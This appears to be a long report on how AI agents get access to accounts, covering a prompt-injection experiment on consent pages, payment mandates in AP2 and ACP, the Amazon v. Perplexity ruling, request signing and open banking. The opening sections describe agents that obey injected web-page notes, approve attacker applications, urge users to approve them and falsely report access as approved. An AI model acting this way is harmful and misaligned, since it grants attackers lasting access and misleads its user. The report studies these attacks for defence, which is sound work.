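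Blocking the request did not remove the attacker's influence on the agent. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access review. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who trusted the advice could open the page and approve the access herself. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that software treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the web page, because it often does.

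### How far the experiment reaches

Each scenario used one main note. Hossen tried three versions of the consent page with Claude Haiku 4.5, including one that asked the reader to review the request first, and the agent approved access every time. The 73 runs are still close to repetitions of two attacks. They show that these attacks worked consistently on these agents, but they are weak evidence of how often other attacks would succeed. On the labelled pages, an older OpenAI model approved access in 4 of 10 runs. With a vaguer note in small print, that model never approved access, and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in 4 of 10 runs.

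Both main models were also weaker than the best available when Hossen published. A newer model might well refuse Hossen's note, since injections rarely succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. But the note reads like ordinary office instructions and contains no order to ignore the user, so it is a harder case than a crude injection.

The consent page was easier to approve than some real ones. It had no button for refusing, though the agent could have left the page, and it did not ask the user to log in again or confirm on another device. An attacker who wanted to read Gmail would also have to get an application past Google's review, or persuade victims to accept one that had not passed.

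The perfect record of the service's check depends on a correct envelope. In some runs, Hossen wrote the envelope by hand. In the others, a simple program extracted it from requests in two fixed forms, and would have returned an empty list for any other wording. Software that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes, either blocking something the user wanted or permitting something she did not. The envelope also left out the scope, so an application the user had named could have asked for more access than she expected.

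The rule is deliberately strict. If the user asks the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, the service refuses the webhook even when the guide is legitimate, and she has to repeat her request and include the webhook's address. That is a small burden for someone setting up one billing system, but an agent that configures dozens of services a day would run into this refusal constantly.

### New grants from an open session

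An agent with an inherited session can create access that outlasts the session. Suppose a user gives her agent a token that can read only the plumber's emails, but also lets it use a browser where she is logged in to her mail. An attacker sends her a forged invoice with instructions to approve a document viewer before opening the bill. The agent opens the mail service's genuine consent page and presses "Allow". The attacker's application now has its own token, possibly for the whole mailbox. The agent's narrow token doesn't prevent this because the agent gave approval through the logged-in session.

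Closing the agent or logging out would not end the attacker's access. The user would have to find the application in her account settings and revoke it, but the agent's summary might have described the approval as a step towards paying the plumber. A forwarding rule, a new collaborator on a code project or an SSH key can also give someone access that lasts after the agent has finished.

Tokens therefore confine an agent only if it has no logged-in sessions for the accounts they are meant to protect. The user can approve each grant in her everyday browser and run the agent in an empty profile. If the agent opens a consent page there, the service requires a login that the agent does not have.

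For a task that needs a live session, the service could require a fingerprint or a confirmation on the user's phone before it creates any new grant. Hossen did not test this, but an agent that controls only the browser could not supply either one. The user would still have to read the request, and people approve broad access too, as the Vercel employee did with "Allow All." Most people connect a new application only occasionally, so extra confirmation is easier to justify here than for ordinary clicks.

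To use Hossen's check, a service would need to know that an agent was operating the session and have a way to receive the envelope without web pages tampering with it. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agents and the applications, so it could arrange this now. For webhooks, it could also put the check in the agent's browser, as ceLLMate does, because the request contains the full address. A consent approval is harder to check from outside the service because the service holds the details of the pending request.

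## Payment credentials limited by amount, merchant and time

Hossen's check worked because the service had a list of exactly what the user had authorised. Two schemes for online shopping build a similar list into the payment credential. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) the same month. Both can limit a payment to one merchant, a maximum amount and a short period, which is far narrower than any Gmail scope.

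### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

AP2 authorises an agent through mandates, which are signed statements of what it may buy and how it may pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the user's card. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed mandate approves one finished checkout.

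If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also describes how an agent can buy something while she is away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the limits for the task.
2. A "trusted surface", which is software with no language model in it, shows her the limits. She confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check, and the software signs the mandates with her key.
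3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
4. The agent's software signs closed mandates for that checkout with the agent's own key. The open mandates specify this key, so a thief who copies them can't use them.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with her limits and issues a payment token if it complies. The merchant checks the basket in the same way and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

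The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the payee, the card, the amount and the date. For repeated purchases, the user can also set a frequency and a total budget. If a purchase breaks a limit, whoever checks it must refuse it and return a signed receipt with an error code. A limit that the checker doesn't recognise counts as broken. The code `invalid_mandate` ends the attempt. The code `unresolved_constraint` means that the checker could not confirm a limit, and the merchant can then bring the user back to approve the finished checkout.

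AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The model therefore must not have access to the key that signs for the user. In a simpler version of AP2, the company that makes the agent shows the user the limits and then signs for her. Merchants and card companies then have to take that company's word that she agreed.

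### The single-use token from OpenAI and Stripe

In ACP, the user saves a card in ChatGPT and approves a purchase. OpenAI sends the card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, who uses it to collect the money. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* requires six fields in the allowance. For a $175 invoice, they might look like this, with the amount in cents:

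```
"allowance": {
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 17500,
  "currency": "usd",
  "checkout_session_id": "the checkout for this invoice",
  "merchant_id": "the plumber",
  "expires_at": "one hour from now"
}
```

OpenAI signs this request, and the specification has no field for the user's signature. Adyen and Checkout.com, two processors that support the scheme, both require a signature made with HMAC, the function macaroons also use. OpenAI and the processor share the key, so either could have produced the signature. The signature protects the request from tampering in transit, but it wouldn't prove to anyone else that the user had agreed.

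The processor enforces the limits. OpenAI's list of errors includes failures to create the token but not charges that exceed the allowance. Lago, a billing software company, documents that payments using Stripe's version fail if the token is invalid, expired or exhausted.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent's side sets the token's maximum to match the transaction total. This stops a merchant from charging more than the total, but it does not record the user's budget. If a deceived agent fills a basket worth $950, the token will allow $950 unless the user notices the total and refuses. An AP2 mandate signed in advance would still contain the user's original limit.

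### The invoice task with a limit of $180

Suppose the plumber takes cards through a provider that supports AP2. At three o'clock, the user signs an open payment mandate that would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["the plumber"] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 18000 },
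    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "iat": "15:00",
  "exp": "16:00"
}
```

The maximum is again in cents, but one example in AP2's documentation gives 100.50 for a field defined as a whole number of cents. A service that read 18000 as dollars would raise the user's limit from $180 to $18,000.

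The table compares this mandate with an ACP token that OpenAI requested at the same time for a $175 bill.

| What a deceived agent attempts | With the AP2 mandate | With the ACP token |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $175 to a fraudster | Refused, wrong payee | Refused, wrong merchant |
| Pay the plumber $950 | Refused, over the limit | Refused, over the limit |
| Pay the plumber at half past four | Refused, expired | Refused, expired |
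| Pay the plumber twice before four | May succeed | Refused, single use |
| Pay the plumber for work nobody did | Succeeds up to $180 | Succeeds if the user approved the false bill |

AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent double payment. That software must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. The credential provider and the card network may refuse duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. An attacker who controlled the agent's software as well as its model might therefore make ten payments of $180, totaling $1,800. The user could limit the mandate to one payment and a total of $180, but the service checking the mandate would have to track both limits. Even without those limits, the money would go only to the plumber, so a stranger would gain nothing unless he controlled the plumber's merchant account.

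The limits protect the user only if they are correct when she signs them. If the agent reads a forged email before drafting the mandate, it may name the fraudster as the payee. The trusted surface would show her that name, but she would have to notice that it was wrong.

AP2 defines limits on a checkout's merchant and items, but not on its delivery address. A deceived agent could buy the shoes the user wanted and send them to a stranger. Developers can define further limits, but each merchant's software would have to recognise them.

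Neither scheme would work yet for many plumbers. AP2 requires the merchant to produce a signed checkout, and a plumber who emails a PDF and asks for a bank transfer doesn't have one. AP2's first version supports cards and similar methods, with bank transfers planned for later. OpenAI's specification accepts only cards.

### Logging in to reach the checkout

The agent may also need a logged-in session before it can use its payment credential, for example if a larger plumbing firm keeps its bills in a customer portal.

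The limits on the credential don't apply to that session. If the shop has the user's card on file, a deceived agent can pay with that card instead of the $180 credential. She could reduce the risk by deleting saved cards and letting the agent check out as a guest. An agent that orders through a merchant's API may not need a browser session, but the merchant has to offer an API.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

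OpenAI cut back Instant Checkout, the first product built on ACP, about six months after launching it in the United States in September 2025. The feature let people buy from Etsy and Shopify sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that OpenAI confirmed the change in March 2026. Shopify's president had just said that around a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools. Shopify, which has millions of merchants, gave Forrester a figure closer to 30 for *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

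Demand from shoppers for buying inside a chat window was also weak. At Walmart, conversion rates were three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent the customer to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). These figures provide little evidence about the token, which Stripe has continued to develop. It now works with tokens from Visa and Mastercard and with the lenders Affirm and Klarna, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*.

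On 13 November 2026, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it lets agents pay without access to the user's card details. It is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. An agent working overnight would therefore have to wait for the user's approval, though OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time.

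OpenAI designed the wallet to work with merchants' existing payment systems, but the merchants' fraud filters may still block it, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Some retailers also ban AI agents from their sites.

AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which will continue developing it. AP2 is also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that Google supports. In the August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform declare support. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies, and there appears to be no public count of real purchases made with its mandates.

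Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of customers' chosen cards, which would let customers keep their rewards (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In October, it demonstrated a separate product for agents that pay one another (Mastercard, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?*, 2026). Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

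With so many schemes, merchants may hesitate to adopt any. Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* reports that businesses worry that a connection they build for one agent will be obsolete six months later. Stripe sells a product that it says will solve this problem, but the history of Instant Checkout suggests that the worry is reasonable.

### Why payments moved first

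Card companies already had much of what limited payment credentials require. Phone wallets were using tokens in place of card numbers long before AI agents could shop, and ACP accepts such tokens too. Visa and Mastercard also set rules for large numbers of banks and merchants, so each shop doesn't have to negotiate with every bank.

Liability gives these companies a reason to use narrow credentials. The card networks have procedures for deciding who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge. Under OpenAI's specification, the merchant and its processor remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments), so the merchant has good reason to want proof that the customer authorised the purchase.

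But these procedures were designed for purchases by people and don't settle who pays for an agent's mistake. If a deceived agent pays a false $175 bill to the right plumber, the user authorised the payment in one sense but didn't want it. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authorising an agent to spend from authorising it to judge. AP2 links the mandates and receipts so they can serve as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves liability to the card networks. The evidence could even count against the user, because her signature would show that she allowed a payment of up to $180.

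Mail services issue tokens too, but Gmail's reading scope covers the whole mailbox, and no organisation sets rules for mail services as the card networks do for payments. If an agent leaks a private message, the user suffers most of the harm, and her mail provider has no routine procedure for compensating her. Mail providers therefore have less reason than payment companies to build narrow credentials, such as one that covers only the plumber's messages.

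Health records are closer to payments in some respects. Many American hospitals already let patients' apps read records through a standard interface with scopes, and regulators can impose common rules. But a leaked diagnosis can't be made private again, whereas a refund can repair most of the damage from a bad payment. That makes narrow access more valuable to the patient, but it is harder to measure the harm from a leak and assign responsibility for it.

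A social network controls its own service, so it could introduce a narrow credential without anyone else's agreement. The credential could let an agent publish one post, or send one message to one person, within the next hour. But as with mail, the user would bear most of the harm from a message sent in her name, so the company has little financial reason to offer this. A limit on reading would also be harder to choose than a limit on spending, because a single message can contain a password-reset link or a medical secret.

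## Amazon v. Perplexity: can a site refuse an agent in its customer's session?

A limited payment credential is little use if the shop blocks the agent. Amazon doesn't want other companies' agents working in its customers' accounts, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet. The dispute is about who is using the account when an agent acts in a customer's session. A district court and an appeals court have given opposite answers.

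### From a private warning to a lawsuit

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent there. In a letter to Perplexity that October, Amazon (2025) said its terms require every agent to act openly and accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. The lawsuit alleges that Amazon blocked the agent on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

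The accusation about Chrome concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a site. Amazon could have blocked Comet's agent with a simple rule if the string had identified it, but Perplexity decided not to identify it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity also knowingly changed the string after the first block. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing software omit such identification every day.

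Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. For its federal claim, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", though the judge had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, which could have compensated Perplexity if the order proved wrong, and that the court refused.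 The appeals court then suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

### Which computer talks to Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works. The clearest description came from McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which the digital rights group EFF filed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations. Suppose a user asks Comet to find toilet paper on Amazon:

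1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions for the next step.
4. The browser on her computer carries out that step, which may send another request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith reads this to mean a person or an organisation, so the assistant, however advanced, is only a tool. The Supreme Court had earlier described access as entering a computer system or part of one, so the remaining issue was whether Perplexity used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The court decided that the user enters them, with the assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending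 back instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity should answer for the assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon's argument has some force, since Safari doesn't choose which products to buy. But the law Amazon invoked concerns entry into the account, which is a separate act from choosing a product.

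The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, customers who asked it to shop for them might be helping to commit it. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to criminal liability.

The court thus treated the access as the user's, just as a site does when it receives her cookie. This helps Perplexity but could hurt a user whose agent does something she never wanted. The court didn't say in its opinion who would be responsible in that case.

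### Why Power Ventures didn't settle the case

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends within Facebook. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

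Like Power, Perplexity had its users' permission and continued after a warning. Smith nevertheless distinguishes the earlier case because the court there assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, and spent most of its analysis on whether that access was authorised. In the Comet case, the court considered only access and did not reach authorisation.

The court also found Perplexity's preferred precedent, a dispute between Meta and a company called BrandTotal, to be an imperfect match. That case involved a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook sent to users, while Comet's assistant goes further and operates the site.

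*Power Ventures* therefore still stands, and it could matter for agents that don't run on the user's computer. With OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, the company's own machine communicates with the site, so the fact that helped Perplexity most would be missing. A court might still decide that the user is the one accessing the site. But under *Power Ventures*, the user's permission might not protect a developer that continued after the site told it to stop.

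### What Amazon can still do

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two hacking claims on the evidence so far. Rijo (2026) goes further in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writing that retailers face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The court interpreted two statutes in one dispute and said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant would change the answer. It also noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

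| How a site might refuse an agent | What it needs | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Sue the developer for hacking | Proof that the developer itself accesses the site | Unlikely to work against Comet on the current evidence |
| Sue the developer over the site's terms | A contract with the developer, or another legal duty | Undecided |
| Act against the customer | Terms that she accepted | Undecided in court, though a site may be able to close her account |
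| Block the agent technically | A way to recognise it | The ruling doesn't forbid it |
| Ask the developer to stay away | The developer's agreement | Meta refused Amazon's request |

Contract law also poses difficulties for Amazon. Its customers accept its terms when they open accounts, but Amazon would have to show that those terms also bind Perplexity, or that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break them. Suing customers would make little business sense. Closing an account is easier, but the customer could lose access to her order history and returns for using a browser Amazon doesn't allow.

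The customer's position under the hacking law is also unsettled. If she is the one accessing Amazon, somebody could still argue that she exceeds her authorisation by using an agent Amazon has forbidden. The court's remarks suggest that a customer who uses Comet to shop on Amazon is unlikely to be criminally liable, but the court didn't have to decide a case against a customer.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had not deferred to the district court's findings and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

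*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove that, it may have the "different record" on which the judges declined to rule.

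Amazon also began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026) first described the dispute in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon had evidently found another way to recognise it.

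### Amazon's reasons and the case for user choice

Amazon's case for control starts with security. Its petition for rehearing describes website owners as "best positioned" to guard against what agents might do, MLex reports. Researchers have shown that web pages can make Comet act against its user's interests, but the evidence about Amazon's own store was weaker. Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks, Perplexity maintained that it had addressed them, and the only example from a shopping site did not involve Amazon. The judges were assessing the danger to Amazon's business, so their doubts don't show that Comet is safe for users.

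Amazon also argues that agents should operate openly and stay away if a business doesn't want them. It compares them to food delivery apps and to travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app deals with the restaurant as a separate business, while Comet works in the customer's own account, more like a friend using her computer. Unlike a friend, though, Comet shops for thousands of people at once and sends screenshots of their accounts to Perplexity.

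According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity maintains that the only relevant access was by Comet's users. It argues in its reply brief, summarised in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), that building a browser or responding automatically to a user's prompts doesn't amount to accessing the sites she visits. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, welcomes the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the law. EFF warns that Amazon's theory would let a site make it a hacking offence to visit with any software it dislikes, including an ad blocker, a price comparison tool or a browser for blind users.

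Both companies have commercial interests in the dispute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports Perplexity's complaint that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements than about making shopping easier. The article also reports that Amazon is developing its own agents, including Buy For Me, which lets customers buy from other brands in Amazon's app. By Amazon's own principle, those brands should be able to refuse Buy For Me. Amazon built an AI assistant into its main search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Keeping outside agents away would protect customers from some risks, but it would also protect Amazon's assistant from competition.

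### Web Bot Auth: signing a request

A user-agent string is weak identification because any program can send any string. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, replaces the claim with a signature. The agent's developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs its requests with the private key. In simplified form, a signed request to an online shop looks like this:

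```
GET /orders
Host: shop.example
Cookie: the user's session cookie
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: covers the host and Signature-Agent,
                 with a creation time, an expiry time,
                 a key ID and the tag "web-bot-auth"
Signature: the signature
```

The shop fetches the public key from `agent.example` and checks the signature. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the shop knows the sender had that developer's private key. Another program can't produce a valid signature by copying the name, and a signature made for one shop won't work at another.

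The signature does not show that the user asked for anything or that the developer is honest. In the basic form above, it also doesn't cover the contents of an order. Like a DPoP proof, it would still be valid if a web page had deceived the agent. The shop learns who runs the agent but still has to decide what to allow.

Identifying the agent could still improve an inherited session. The cookie identifies the account, and the signature shows that an agent is acting. The shop could then let the agent track parcels and fill a basket but ask the customer to confirm an order or a new delivery address on her phone. That would be close to delegation, though the shop would have to write these rules.

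Signing requests is harder for an agent like Comet, which runs on the user's device, than for one in a data centre. A company can keep its private key on its own servers, but users could extract a key shipped in every copy of a browser, just as they can extract a desktop app's client secret. Perplexity could instead sign requests on its servers or give each copy a temporary key. Signing on its servers would give Perplexity more information about which sites each user visits. It might also help Amazon argue that Perplexity takes part in the access, although no court has considered this.

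The larger obstacle is that a site may refuse an agent that identifies itself. Amazon wanted Comet to identify its agent so that Amazon could block it, and Perplexity had little reason to cooperate. Web Bot Auth can't solve this, because a missing signature doesn't prove that a person is making the request. A site that rejects signed agents would mostly block agents that identify themselves honestly.

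### What a site gains by offering scoped access

A shop could instead give agents tokens with narrow scopes, such as permission only to track parcels or to return a single item. This could give the shop control over each agent and reduce its spending on detection. Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to find and block Comet, and the district court put the company's costs at significantly more than $5,000.

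Amazon has to weigh these benefits against its advertising revenue. Techdirt describes a store designed to make people buy more than they came for, which has no effect on an agent that buys only the toilet paper. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* also describes outside agents as a threat to the company's advertising. A scoped token would make Amazon safer for agents and easier to use without looking at the page. In Modern Retail (2025), industry analyst Scot Wingo expects Amazon to resist becoming "the back end of the internet" for some time.

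Other sites have different reasons to cooperate. A company that sells subscriptions to project software loses little when an agent updates a task for a paying customer, and good access for agents may help it win business. A small shop might welcome any sale, but it will probably wait until the software it rents supports such tokens.

The ruling affects these incentives in two ways. If Amazon had won, a large site could have kept agents out by threatening their developers with the hacking law, without offering an alternative. Now it has to rely on contracts and technical blocks, so it has more reason to offer agents something better than the ordinary page. But a site that doesn't care which software its customers use doesn't need to do anything, because agents will get in anyway. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The first probably matters more for sites that agents visit heavily,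 and the second for other sites.

### What a developer gains by using it

An agent that inherits sessions can support every site on the day it launches, without the registrations and reviews that tokens often require. If a careful company limits its agent to tokens, the agent will look worse in most comparisons than a competitor's that works on every site. The user and the site also bear much of the damage when an agent misuses a session, so the developer has less reason to avoid inheriting sessions.

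Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that the ruling potentially gives AI developers some protection. That protection is clearest for software on the user's own computer, where an agent can also most easily inherit the user's logins. A developer worried about the CFAA may therefore prefer the user's browser to an isolated one in the cloud. But the court's reasoning would seem to apply equally to an agent in a separate profile on the same computer, so the developer might not have to accept the wider authority that usually comes with using the user's browser.

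Scoped access still has advantages for developers. A documented interface is less likely to break when a site moves a button, and one request can replace a long series of screenshots and clicks. An agreement with the site also removes the risk that half the product will suddenly stop working, as Muse's shopping on Amazon did. These advantages matter most to a developer with business customers, who will ask what the agent can reach and who is responsible for it, and less to a young company trying to show that its agent can do anything.

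A site can also make the broad session less useful. It could ask every customer for a fresh confirmation before sending an order to a new address, while letting agents with a suitable token track parcels or return items without interruption. Developers would then have a reason to use the token for those tasks, and the site wouldn't have to recognise every agent that arrived without one. Human customers would face extra confirmations too, so a shop has reason to add only a few. The token would also have to cover what people want done, or developers would go back to the session. Banks had this problem when budgeting apps logged in with customers' passwords.

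## From shared bank passwords to bank-issued tokens

Budgeting apps were using their customers' bank passwords more than twenty years before browsing agents began using their users' cookies. A customer who wanted to see all her accounts in one place gave an app her online banking username and password. The app logged in as her and copied her balances and transactions from the bank's pages, a practice called screen scraping. Banks have since replaced much of this with tokens they issue. Banks in Britain and the European Union did so under legal pressure, while large banks in the United States have mostly switched without a rule in force.

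### Logging in as the customer

Many apps left the scraping to aggregators, companies such as Plaid that collect bank data for many apps. The Kansas City Fed briefing *Data Aggregators* describes scraping as the main way apps got this data before newer methods arrived. Plaid now connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions and serves 7,000 companies, according to PCBB's newsletter for bankers (2026).

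Scraping spread quickly because banks didn't have to build anything or agree to it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimates in *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) that by 2022 at least 100 million consumers had given an outside company access to their accounts. Such companies accessed or tried to access accounts at least 50 billion times that year, by scraping and other means.

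A password gave an app much more authority than it needed. A budgeting app only had to read transactions, but it could see everything on the customer's banking pages and might be able to move her money. If she wanted to share one account and not another, scraping gave her no way to enforce that. A commenter quoted in American Banker's *Banks and fintechs unload on CFPB's open banking plan* warns that with scraping, "any tailoring of the consumer's authorization vanishes". To cut off one app, she generally had to change her password, which cut off all the others too.

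With a bank-issued token, as with a Gmail token, the app never receives the customer's password. The Kansas City Fed (2022) explains that customers can control how much data they share, and what type, because their banks act as gatekeepers. Many app makers compete with the banks, so they had reason to worry about the banks having that role.

The CFPB found nearly universal agreement that safer methods should replace scraping. But each bank first had to decide to build an interface, and banks and apps then struggled to agree on terms.

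### Nine British banks under orders

Britain's competition authority ordered the country's nine largest banks and building societies to build interfaces that other companies could connect to. The system opened on 13 January 2018, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026). Open Banking Limited maintains the common standard that the banks follow. A company needs authorisation from a regulator before it can connect, and there are 145 authorised providers, according to Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026).

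Use of open banking in the UK has grown steadily. It had 7 million users in January 2023, five years after the launch, according to FF News' *UK reaches 7 million Open Banking users milestone*. By March 2025, Open Banking Limited counted 13.3 million active users, or one in five consumers and businesses. In June 2026, it recorded 18.81 million connections. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* points out that one person can have several connections, so this is not a count of people.

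Customers also made 40.16 million payments through the system that June. For about four-fifths of these, the customer approved a single payment at her bank. The rest were variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves limits once, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and a provider can then make payments within them. An agent working overnight would need something close to this. So far people have used variable recurring payments mainly to move money between their own accounts. In December 2025, Payment Expert's *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* (2025) reported that the first commercial versions were about to start.

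### The EU's directive and its replacement

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, also took effect in January 2018 and applied to British banks. It gave licensed companies the right to read payment accounts and start payments if the customer agreed, and a bank could not require a contract first. PSD2 did not set a common format. A bank could build a separate interface for licensed companies or let them identify themselves and use the same pages as its customers.

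*PSD3 and PSR Published*, by the law firm Matheson, lists uneven performance and inconsistent implementation across member states among PSD2's persistent problems. The directive also covered only payment accounts. Developers who wanted their apps to include a customer's savings or mortgage had no right to an interface for those accounts, so they had a reason to keep scraping.

The European Commission proposed rules to replace PSD2 in June 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). The final texts appeared on 23 April 2026, and in *Impact of PSD3* (2026) Clifford Chance expected formal adoption by early summer. The new rules apply 18 months after official publication, according to The Fine Print (2026), a lawyer's blog, so PSD2 still governs access in late 2026.

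Under the new rules, banks must maintain a dedicated interface, with some exceptions, and give customers a dashboard to see and withdraw each company's access, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* adds that the rules prohibit scraping through the customer's pages. They also bar banks from obstructing providers in certain ways, such as making customers prove their identity more often than necessary.

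### American banks without a rule in force

Congress gave Americans a right to their financial data in Section 1033 of a 2010 law, but the CFPB did not finish the detailed rule until October 2024. The rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets, and the data included 24 months of transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. Banks had to provide a free interface, and letting apps scrape did not meet that requirement. Apps could collect only the data their service reasonably needed and had to ask customers to renew their permission every year. The rule did not ban scraping outright, according to Sidley's *CFPB Releases Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights*.

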